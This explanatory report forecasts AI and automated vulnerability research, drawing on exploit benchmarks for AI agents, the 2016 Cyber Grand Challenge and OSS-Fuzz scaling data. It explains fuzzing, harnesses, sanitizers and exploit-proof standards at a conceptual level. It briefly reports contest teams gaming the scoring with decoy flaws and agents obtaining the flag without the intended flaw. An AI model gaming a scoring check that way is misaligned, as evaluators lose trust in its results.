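# Forecasting autonomous vulnerability research from competition and fuzzing track records

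## What is being forecast and how a machine proves a finding

Vulnerability research means finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit, showing that they are real, and getting them fixed. For decades skilled people did most of this work by hand, with support from automatic tools. AI systems now do parts of it, and sometimes all of it, without human help. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has run two contests for fully automatic systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 and the AI Cyber Challenge of 2025. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a pipeline of AI agents that validated 948 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them in a single run.

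A forecaster who wants to predict how quickly machines will get better at finding vulnerabilities on their own has to know what each competition or fuzzing record measures and how to verify that its findings are real.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave differently from how its programmers intended. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a bug is also a vulnerability if someone could use it to break the program's security, for instance to read data they have no right to see. The boundary between the two depends on the definition, and the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists more than a dozen definitions from official documents. One covers any error in software that causes unintended behaviour. Another requires a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability,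 the three things that computer security protects. The same set of bugs would yield a much larger count under the broad definition than under the narrow one, so totals from different projects are comparable only if the projects used the same definition.

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. A proof of vulnerability, which many researchers call a proof of concept, is an input that only has to demonstrate the flaw when the program runs. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw.

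A zero-day is a real vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. It stops being a zero-day once they learn of it, but attackers can still use it on any unpatched machine. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable.

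### The steps of vulnerability research

Work on a single flaw has five steps. A researcher notices suspect code, triggers the flaw with an input that makes the program go wrong there, and argues that the fault matters for security. An attacker, or a defender who wants to know how serious the flaw is, may then turn it into a working exploit. Finally, someone patches the flaw.

These steps call for different skills. Noticing a flaw mostly means reading code, often a lot of it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on projects with a median size of about 613,000 lines. To trigger a flaw, a researcher must work out which input will steer the program to the faulty spot. Exploiting it means using the error to gain useful control despite the system's defences. Patching it requires understanding the cause and fixing it without breaking anything else.

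Because the skills differ, success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Wijayadi and colleagues gave three AI agents the same 100 real vulnerabilities from 53 open-source projects. The agents saw the compiled programs from before and after each fix, but no source code. OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6, triggered 88% of the flaws and exploited 20%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, triggered 85% and exploited 6%. Kimi Code, running Kimi K3, triggered 64% and exploited none. Codex's triggering rate was only three percentage points higher than Claude Code's, but its exploitation rate was more than three times as high, a difference that could not have been predicted from the triggering scores. In many of the failed attempts, the agent reproduced a crash but got nothing useful from it.

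*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation into 16 abilities and tests each one separately on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the program, but only GPT-5.5 got close to full control, and only on one flaw. Under the same effort limit, Mythos Preview, a non-public Anthropic model, used 18 of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code. Every model had the patch and a short description of the flaw, so the test does not measure their ability to discover flaws.

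Models can also suddenly start succeeding at a step where they had almost always failed. Anthropic had its model Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. (These figures count successful attempts, not distinct flaws.) A trend line through the earlier models' exploitation scores would have been flat and close to zero.

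Agents' ability to patch flaws also varies independently of their ability to trigger them. Shi and colleagues tested agents on 615 known vulnerabilities in two settings. In the easier one, the agent received the crash report and an input that triggered the flaw, and only had to write the patch. In the harder one, it received only the code and had to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82.3% of the tasks in the easier setting and 19.2% in the harder. GPT-5.2-Codex was the best at triggering flaws, at 30.2%, and the worst at patching them, at 58.5%. Newer models, tested on an enlarged set of 920 tasks, raised the top patching score only from 82.3% to 87.1%, but raised the top score in the harder setting from 22.6% to 65.9%. A forecast that treats "vulnerability research" as one quantity hides these different rates of improvement.

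### Fuzzing, harnesses and sanitizers

Fuzzing, the oldest of the relevant methods, means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 paper about a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs.

Suppose a program that prints name badges sets aside room for 20 characters, but its author forgot to check the length of the name. A fuzzer tests the program by generating millions of names, including empty ones, ones full of odd symbols and ones 500 characters long. But the fuzzer outputs raw bytes, and the program takes a name, a job title and a layout. So someone writes a harness, a small program that sorts the bytes into those fields and calls the function that prints the badge.

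Eventually the fuzzer tries a name of 21 characters, and the program writes the last one into memory that belongs to something else. The program may crash, or it may continue and print a slightly wrong badge, which the fuzzer does not detect. A sanitizer makes such errors detectable by adding checks when the program is compiled. These checks stop the program and produce a report as soon as it writes outside the space for 20 characters. They also slow the program down. Manès and colleagues give an average slowdown of 73% for AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer that catches many memory errors but not all of them. The program still runs fast enough to use the checks on every one of several million inputs.

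A poor harness makes the fuzzer's results unreliable. If the real badge program always fills in a default layout and the harness does not, the fuzzer will report a crash that no user could cause. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this work, lists such spurious crashes among the effects of bad harnesses. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) explains that someone also has to update harnesses as the program around them changes.

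Suppose the badge program misbehaves only when the badge number, stored in 32 bits, is exactly 42. A random guess has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being right, so a fuzzer that guesses blindly needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the fuzzer can detect when one of the number's four bytes is right, it can keep that byte and vary the next. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes four rounds of about 256 tries, or roughly a thousand in all, and the final check stays the same. Several of the fuzzers in Manès and colleagues' survey split comparisons in this way.

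### What an automatic check can decide

A verifier is an automatic check on whether an output is correct. In fuzzing, the verifier checks whether a run went wrong, and researchers call it a "bug oracle". Developers can also use a verifier's results as rewards for training models, and these are called verifiable rewards.

A crash is easy for a machine to verify. The operating system reports it and the sanitizer identifies the type of error, and neither step depends on what the program is for. Anyone can run the input again and will usually get the same crash. For known flaws, Wijayadi and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the input must cause the expected failure in the old version of the program and no failure in the patched one.

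"This is a serious flaw" is a different kind of claim. Suppose the badge program prints a staff badge for any visitor who types "staff" as a job title. Nothing crashes and no memory error occurs, but the program has broken a rule about who may have a staff badge, and that rule may not be written anywhere in the code. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on web browsers, notes that most fuzzers rely on memory sanitizers, which cannot detect such logic errors. Shi and colleagues report that their own sanitizer-based test also leaves out injection flaws, concurrency errors and web security problems. Some of these can be checked automatically, but only after a person has written down the rule or found a second program that should behave identically to compare against.

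A genuine crash may or may not be serious. Whether the badge program's overflow matters depends on what sits in the neighbouring memory and on whether outsiders can type in names. Microsoft built a tool that uses rules of thumb to sort crashes into four grades, from "exploitable" to "not likely exploitable". Manès and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tested whether such tools grade correctly. AI reviewers need checking too. An account on Openwall (2026), a site that carries security announcements, describes an AI pipeline that re-examined 63 findings that still looked serious and dropped 36. Two others were first rated as ways to gain higher privileges on the machine, but a later pass through the source code refuted both. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes a pipeline in which AI judges filter out likely false positives and security engineers then confirm the strongest candidates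 by hand.

A working exploit shows that a finding is real. Testers can place a secret on the target machine and check whether the agent retrieves it, which is also how capture-the-flag contests keep score. An agent can sometimes get the secret without using the flaw, so Wijayadi and colleagues read the agents' logs by hand and rejected those cases. A failed exploit is inconclusive, because the flaw may be harmless or the agent may be too weak to exploit it.

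The obvious check on a patch, running the triggering input again to see that the crash is gone, has a similar weakness. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of an existing test of 300 repairs, but questions that figure because a patch can suppress one crash without fixing the defect, or break something that used to work. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of their own passing patches suppressed the crash but left the defect in place.

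### Four quantities and a growth curve

A forecast needs a number to follow over time, and the published records offer four.

The share of known flaws found is the easiest measure to compare between systems, because every system faces the same list. *CyberGym*, a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, asks agents to produce inputs that trigger them. *CyberGym* (2025) reports that the best combination of agent and model at launch succeeded on 22.0%. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing the budget. In Shi and colleagues' harder setting, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 4.4% of tasks at one dollar per task and 20.7% at ten dollars. Models may also have read about old flaws during training. Shi and colleagues compared results on flaws from before and after the models' training cut-offs. Under the ten-dollar cap, Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of the earlier flaws and 18.8% of the later ones. For GPT-5.2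 the figures were 21.7% and 13.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Counting distinct new flaws avoids the memory problem, since nobody has written about them yet. *CyberGym* also reports finding 34 zero-days. Distinct flaws are hard to count, however, because one defect can cause thousands of crashes in different places. The usual method groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to each, which can make one defect look like many bugs. Manès and colleagues describe a case in which a more careful method reduced millions of Internet Explorer crash reports to a single bug. A count also grows when someone spends more or searches more software, even if ability has not improved.

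Cost per finding adjusts the number of findings for the money spent. OpenAI's run on Linux cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). That figure covers the use of the model, but not the wages of the people who built the pipeline or the time of the maintainers who must deal with 948 reports. Cost per finding also depends on the target, because flaws are harder to find in software that has already been searched thoroughly.

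A model's time horizon, or task length, is how long a task can take a human expert and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate. This measure is attractive because it puts easy and hard work on one scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a security contest for high schools in 2025 and solved nothing in a professional one. A percentage from either contest alone would mislead, whereas a time horizon is meant to show where between those two levels of difficulty the system starts to fail.

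If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its growth follows the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time, in the same units as t. Take a quantity that starts at 1 hour and doubles every 6 months. After 18 months it has doubled three times and stands at 8 hours; after three years it stands at 64. With a doubling time of 9 months, the figures would be 4 hours and 16. Small errors in d grow into large ones in H, and the further out the forecast reaches, the worse this gets.

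The formula suits task length and, for a while, counts of new flaws. It also works for cost if the cost halves at regular intervals. It cannot describe a share for long, because a share cannot exceed 100%. A share of 22%, for example, can double only twice, to 88%. Any two measurements of a growing quantity give some value of d, so a doubling time is reliable only when several measurements, taken in the same way, lie close to one curve.

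## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether machines could find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines attacked one another's copies of the same programs for about nine hours, and the rules barred their builders from intervening. A referee system ran each attack and patch to check it, and DARPA later published the scoring data. The contest could therefore serve as an early point on a growth curve, if its scores track the ability to find flaws.

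### Entrants and programs

The Cyber Grand Challenge started with 104 teams, of which 28 took part in the qualifying event in June 2015 and seven reached the final, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson's slides from the team that came second. Each team entered a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. In the qualifier, the systems had 24 hours to work through 131 programs.

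Authors wrote these programs specially for the contest, so no machine could have encountered them before. The authors deliberately put at least one flaw, called a synthetic vulnerability, in each program and had to supply an input that proved the flaw was real. The organisers therefore knew about at least some of the flaws in advance.

The machines received only compiled programs, which consist of processor instructions without the readable names and comments of source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. A program on DECREE can make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, such as receiving data, sending data or getting more memory, and it cannot store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the third-placed team's account, reports that many team members credit this simplicity more than anything else with making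 the contest possible.

The programs were also simple services, much smaller than most real ones, according to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the scoring. DARPA's 2025 contest used real open-source software instead, according to another 2026 review titled *SoK*, which covers that contest.

### The standard of proof

In the qualifier, any input that crashed a program counted as a proof of vulnerability. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company's system found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest total of any entrant. The system also patched 94 programs, but the patches slowed them down, and it finished ninth and missed the final. By the company's own measurements of speed and memory use, it should have come second.

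In the final, the referee accepted two kinds of proof, and a crash alone was not enough. A machine could crash the program while setting two of the processor's registers, one of which holds the address of the next instruction, to values agreed with the referee beforehand. This stood in for taking control of a computer. Or the machine could make the program leak four consecutive bytes from a block of secret random data, which stood in for stealing a password or a key. The data changed each time the program started, so a machine could not reuse an old answer. Even so, one team's machine sometimes submitted random guesses at the secret, and Price and colleagues report that one guess was right.

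In each round of at least five minutes, a machine earned points for every program in play:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed the organisers' tests or used noticeably more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no opponent proved a flaw in the machine's copy during that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n is the number of opponents, out of six, against which the machine's own proof worked. A perfect round therefore earned 400 points per program. A machine that neither patched a program nor successfully attacked opponents' copies, and whose own copy nobody successfully attacked, got 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200. Replacing a program with a patched version took it out of service for a round, so the machine scored nothing for that program in that round.

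A machine that did nothing in the qualifier would have scored zero, because each patch had to stop at least one of the organisers' proofs. The organisers did not use those proofs in the final because they expected the proofs to stop working once machines began replacing programs. As a result, a program with a serious flaw counted as secure as long as no opponent could exploit it.

The teams also found ways to score that had little to do with understanding flaws. Price and colleagues had designed the scoring on the maxim that "you get what you measure". The organisers wanted narrow repairs, so they penalised patches that used extra memory or processor time. But they had also padded the small programs with unnecessary data and calculations to make the measurements steadier, so teams could strip out the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for general-purpose defences. One team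 put an easy decoy flaw, which nobody could reach on the contest hardware, into most of its patched programs, and several opponents wasted attacks on it.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

All the leading machines combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and builds a set of equations that it must satisfy for the program to take a particular path. A fuzzer that guesses blindly needs billions of tries to find the one badge number, 42, that makes the badge program misbehave, whereas a symbolic executor derives the equation "badge number = 42" from the program's comparison and solves it in one step.

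But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^30 possible paths, more than a billion, and each path needs its own equations. Fuzzing works better on large programs because it doesn't solve equations and each run takes little compute. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) reports that the fuzzer Trail of Bits built for the contest could do about a million runs an hour in a single process.

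Mayhem, the winning machine, ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side. ForAllSecure had developed it from a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. ForAllSecure's David Brumley, quoted in Defense One (2016), said that the fuzzer found shallow bugs quickly, the symbolic executor got deeper into the program, and the two exchanged interesting inputs through a shared database. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. These figures count each bug under the method that made the final discovery, although the symbolic executor had often brought the fuzzer to the right part of the program first.

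That split does not show how many of the bugs fuzzing alone would have found. Manouchehri (2017), in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, quotes the researcher Dave Aitel asking whether equation solving made the fuzzers 10% better or only 1%, and which bugs no machine could find and why. Team Shellphish write that every finalist used the same open-source fuzzer, AFL, so the machines' search methods may have been more alike than their separate designs suggest.

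### What the machines found

The final used 82 challenges, each consisting of one program or a few that worked together. The machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of them, or 24%. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes further counts from Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, showing that the machines found unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 and that most of the flaws were stack overflows, a simple and long-known kind of memory error. Because some flaws were unintended, the 24% does not cleanly measure how many planted flaws the machines could find.

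When the machines succeeded, they were fast. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*, part of the official archive, records the first proofs against two programs in the third round, less than 20 minutes after the start. Some challenges recreated famous flaws, including Heartbleed, and Davidson reports that machines found and patched critical vulnerabilities of this kind in under five minutes.

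The stricter standard of proof probably explains much of the low total. In the qualifier, which required only a crash, entrants crashed about 70% of the programs, and Shellphish planned its strategy assuming that machines would exploit a similar share in the final. Its machine, Mechanical Phish, found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced working exploits for only 15. The team attributes part of the shortfall to mistakes in its software, one of which disabled exploitation of all challenges made up of several programs.

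The table combines the final scores with counts from Team Shellphish.

| Machine (team) | Score | Challenges it exploited | Challenges on which opponents exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
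| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The teams differed even more in patching than in attacking. Mechanical Phish generated patches for 78 of the 82 challenges, then withdrew ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. It submitted 107 replacement programs, some duplicated because of a software error. Only Galactica submitted more, with 108, while Mayhem patched just ten programs.

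### How an idle machine won

Mayhem stopped playing well before the end. Its builders describe the failure in Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast from their own company. They noticed that the machine had stopped sending network traffic and asked DARPA to let them restart it. DARPA refused, because the failure was Mayhem's own and the contest was a test of full autonomy. The builders assumed they had lost. They never established the cause of the failure, but they think the machine was taking in data too slowly and submitting work for rounds that had already finished.

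fuzyll (2016), a pseudonymous analyst, used DARPA's raw data to ask how a machine that did nothing for the last 30 or so of 96 rounds could win. The analysis calculated the score of an imaginary entrant that never attacked and never patched. That entrant would have scored 258,500 points and come third, which carried a prize of $750,000. The maximum possible score was 568,800, so Mayhem earned 47% of it and the imaginary entrant 45%.

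Mayhem gained its entire advantage over the imaginary entrant in the first 30 rounds. It was 11,701 points ahead at that point and 11,542 ahead after the remaining 66 rounds. When Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49, it led Xandra by about 9,500 points. Xandra played on for another 46 rounds but closed the gap by only about 1,500 points. With most programs unexploited, a machine that did nothing collected 200 points per program per round, while an active one kept losing points to downtime and faulty patches.

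fuzyll's figure rests on two assumptions: that the organisers scored each round correctly, and that the recorded attacks were the only ones that would have worked. Some attacks may have failed because every opponent had already patched, though they would have succeeded against an entrant that never did. But Team Shellphish made a separate estimate, counting a program as exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it, and got 255,678 points, which is still enough for third place. They also doubt that patches hid many attacks, given how few programs Mayhem patched.

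A different patching strategy could have changed the order at the top. Shellphish patched nearly everything and lost about 17,000 points to downtime. The team calculated that its system, Mechanical Phish, would have come second with the same exploits and no patches, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking it. Availability scores were also noisy, differing between teams by up to 1.6 percentage points in a program's first round, before any team could have changed the program. Shellphish, which had the lowest of these scores, calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' values could have reordered every place except first.

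The ranking looks quite different when only attack is counted. Davidson places Mayhem sixth for attack, sixth for defence and first for availability over the whole game. Yet in the first 49 rounds Mayhem exploited ten challenges, more than any other machine, while Mechanical Phish exploited six. Mayhem was evidently a strong bug finder for half the contest, but for much of the rest it was idle and kept its services available. Its final score combines both periods. For a forecast, the 20 proved challenges out of 82 and each machine's count of exploits are more useful than the points.

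### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, against 14 of the world's best human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that any finish except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem finished last, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's PPP, had 113,555. Brumley, who led Mayhem's company and also mentored PPP, says the machine was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. In one case, PPP suspected a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

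Mayhem's score was 63% of the winners', but this ratio does not measure their relative ability. The human contest used the Cyber Grand Challenge format, and its organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), explain that they graded teams on availability and efficiency as well as security. A machine could therefore earn some points by keeping its services running. The contest also suited Mayhem because it used small compiled programs in a format Mayhem's builders had spent two years preparing for.

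### Twenty-eight cents per bug

Brumley also describes a much larger search, in which researchers ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs, every one available in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Mayhem produced 2.6 million crashes, which the researchers traced to 13,875 new bugs. It also produced 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. These figures are rough, since multiplying them by the counts gives different totals, about $3,900 for the bugs and $5,250 for the exploits.

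The prices are low partly because Mayhem searched Debian's programs. These include thousands of small utilities, many of which had probably never been searched systematically for memory errors. Fewer than 2% of the bugs led to an exploit, so the price of 28 cents applies mostly to bugs that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Brumley contrasts the $21 with the $145,000 that one expert won in 2016 for three working exploits, but those were against Chrome, Edge and Safari, which their makers spend heavily to protect. OpenAI paid $1,280 per vulnerability in its 2026 search of Linux, which is a different kind of target again, so comparing that figure with Brumley's would make it look as if finding vulnerabilities had become more expensive.

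### Expectations and what followed

DARPA had high hopes in 2016. *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) quotes Walker calling the event a "proof of principle" and comparing it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was short but led to longer ones. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* lists expert-level analysis and repair of software, at machine speed and across whole enterprises, among the expected benefits. People closer to the machines were more cautious. fuzyll thought the results showed that the systems were still far from being able to replace a human analyst, and Team Shellphish called their entry a "glorified research prototype" that could handle Linux programs only if they used very few of the operating system's features.

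An early test of the technology on everyday software shows how much work remained. In August 2016 Trail of Bits ran its contest system, Cyberdyne, on zlib, a compression library found in almost every internet-connected device. Instead of adapting Cyberdyne to Linux, the company rebuilt zlib by hand for DECREE, the contest's operating system, and wrote the small programs that fed it inputs. The search was automatic, and it found no new memory errors. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this, since many people had already examined zlib, and they note that the audit cost thousands of dollars less than a human one. In 2018 they predicted that individual developers would soon be able to afford automatic audits.

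Fuzzing spread as Google and others began running it continuously on open-source projects, but systems that could find, prove and patch flaws without human help mostly did not. By 2020 Mayhem was a commercial product that still worked only on programs for Linux-based systems. Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* lists a handful of flaws it found in networking devices, a Netflix video feature and an aircraft's software. According to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, its users included the US Air Force, Navy and Army and the internet company Cloudflare, and ForAllSecure had a $45 million Pentagon contract to extend it to more military software. By then Brumley described it as a tool meant to make human experts more productive, not to replace them.

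## Large-scale fuzzing and the rising cost of the next bug

In December 2016, four months after the Cyber Grand Challenge final, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. A project's developers supply harnesses and instructions for building the program. Google supplies the machines, fuzzes each project at least once a day by default, and files an initially private report whenever an input triggers an error. The service has searched some projects for years, so its records show how discoveries accumulate when a search never stops and its method changes only slowly. Newer systems should be compared with that record, and DARPA's 2025 contest also used fuzzing as its baseline.

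### The published totals

Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that, after five months, the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. Most later totals come from successive versions of the project's front page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The index site Ecosyste.ms has a copy of that page from August 2023, and deps.dev's *Introducing OSS-Fuzz insights* gives a count for July 2023. The figure for late 2024 comes from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024).

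| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | What the total counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | 1,000 | 264 (potential) | found | Chang and colleagues |
| January 2021 | 375 | 25,000 | not given | found | Google |
| June 2021 | 500 | 30,000 | not given | found | OSS-Fuzz |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | 8,900 | identified and fixed | OSS-Fuzz |
| July 2023 | 1,000 | 30,600 | 9,600 | identified and fixed | deps.dev |
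| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 10,000 | identified and fixed | Ecosyste.ms |
| November 2024 | not given | not given | 11,000 | reported and fixed | Google |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 | identified and fixed | Google |

The May 2025 count is the newest. Google later updated the front page to list support for one more programming language but left the count unchanged.

Nearly all these figures are round numbers with "over" in front of them, and their meaning has shifted. Between June 2021 and February 2023 the total fell from 30,000 bugs to 28,000 because Google had switched from counting bugs found to counting bugs found and fixed. The total then rose by 2,600 in five months and by 5,400 in the next month. A real surge of that size is unlikely, and someone probably changed the query behind the number or replaced an outdated figure. The vulnerability totals, which have the same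 problem, appear to have risen by about 67 a month from August 2023 to November 2024 and by about 333 a month over the next half-year. A growth curve fitted to those three points would show a fivefold acceleration, much of which could come from rounding and irregular updates.

These errors matter less over longer periods. OSS-Fuzz added about 24,000 bugs in the 44 months to January 2021, or 545 a month, and 25,000 in the next 52 months, or 480 a month. The second rate is too low because the 2025 total leaves out unfixed bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) implies an upper figure of about 1,000 a month since January 2021. It covers all 72,660 reports in the service's public tracker, including ones that nobody could reproduce.

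Meanwhile the number of projects more than tripled, from 375 to the 1,288 that Shirai and colleagues counted in January 2025. If projects joined at an even pace, the average project yielded about 2.6 bugs a month before 2021 and between 0.6 and 1.2 afterwards. The total number of bugs found has grown roughly linearly, but this required a steady supply of new projects.

### Finds per project

Shirai and colleagues measured the decline within projects directly. They took 878 projects that had been in the service long enough to have at least 365 coverage measurements (coverage is the share of a program's lines that the fuzzer's inputs execute). Together these projects had gone through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. For each session number i they calculated

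R(i) = P(i) / F(i)

where F(i) is the number of projects that had an i-th session and P(i) is the number in which that session found a bug.

The first fuzzing session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session, the share had dropped to 4.9%. From then until the 2,263rd session, the median was 2.19%, with a slight downward drift. Most projects have one session a day, so the steep part of the decline lasts less than a month. At 2.19%, a project that Google has fuzzed for years still has about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

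Fuzzing a new project therefore turns up many old bugs at first and few after that. The initial number can be large even if other people have fuzzed the software before. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding two related image-processing projects to OSS-Fuzz in the winter of 2017–18. Researchers had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one researcher had remarked that no trivial finds were left. OSS-Fuzz found security issues in each project within hours and eventually found more than 425 in the two combined. In its first five months, the service had found 264 potential vulnerabilities across all 47 of its projects.

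The session figures record whether a session found any bugs, not how many, and they don't distinguish harmless crashes from dangerous ones. Some developers also fuzz their code privately before publishing it, so the figures omit bugs that OSS-Fuzz would otherwise have found.

### Adding machines to the same search

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much adding computing power helps when fuzzers find fewer new bugs. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They fuzzed the largest group, 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz with a total of 58.3 million lines of code, in six-hour runs with four repetitions. For a second group of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, they repeated the six-hour runs 20 times. They fuzzed a third group of six programs for 96 hours, except for libxml2,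 which they fuzzed for 90 days.

Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded time of each discovery by two for two machines, by four for four machines, and so on. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and lose nothing to coordination, so matching the simulated results would take more real machines. In a small test, 32 fuzzers that did not share their inputs did little better than 32 that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

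The first of two reported results is that more machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. With 512 simulated machines, the time needed to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs fell from 5 hours 55 minutes to under a minute. The method guarantees this speedup because it simulates the extra machines by dividing every time by 512.

Within a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs. When Böhme and Falk plotted additional known vulnerabilities against the number of doublings, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. The same held for the number of runs that ended in a crash and for most measures of code coverage.

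On some programs, progress fell short of a straight line. On Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic, 64 simulated machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. But on libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through the 90-day runs, producing two straight-line phases instead of one, so a forecast from the first phase would have been too low.

The evidence is also weaker for vulnerabilities than for coverage. LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so the study counted programs that had crashed at least once, not successive bugs in the same program. Böhme and Falk also removed the starting inputs that OSS-Fuzz projects normally supply, because with them the fuzzer often stopped making discoveries soon after it started. Their curves therefore describe a search from scratch, whereas fuzzing has already made the easy discoveries in OSS-Fuzz's long-standing projects.

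### The arithmetic of the next bug

Suppose that each further bug found in a day needs twice the machines. Then b extra bugs need

M = M0 × 2^b

machines, where M0 is the number at the start. Ten extra bugs need 2^10 = 1,024 times as many machines, and twenty need about a million times as many. The last bug always costs as much as everything before it. If the search began with one machine, going from nine extra bugs to ten means adding 512 machines to the 512 already running.

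The multiple does not have to be two. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five critical ones in a month. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Each additional bug then multiplies the number of machines needed by about 2.5, since 2.5 to the fifth power is roughly 100, and ten bugs multiply it by 10,000.

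By the same formula, if faster computers double the number of inputs that a fixed budget buys every two years, a fuzzer working on unchanged code will find one more bug on that budget every two years. Exponential growth in speed produces only linear growth in the number of bugs found. Small differences in bug counts can therefore correspond to large differences in efficiency. A fuzzer that finds three more bugs than another in the same time may be eight times as fast. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs.

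Their explanation starts from a single bug. If each input has a chance p of triggering it, the chance that n inputs trigger it at least once is

Q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

While the chance of finding a given bug is small, doubling the number of inputs almost doubles it. Past about 63%, each doubling adds less as the chance approaches 100%. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of these chances over all the bugs in the program.

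Now suppose the badge program has a long series of bugs, each half as likely to turn up as the one before. One input in a million triggers the first, one in two million the second, and one in four million the third. A machine that runs a million inputs a day has a 63% chance of finding the first bug that day, 39% for the second and 22% for the third. With two machines the chances become 86%, 63% and 39%. Each bug after the first is now as likely to be found as the previous bug was with one machine. The expected number of bugs found that day rises by almost one, and doubling the machines again adds about one more.

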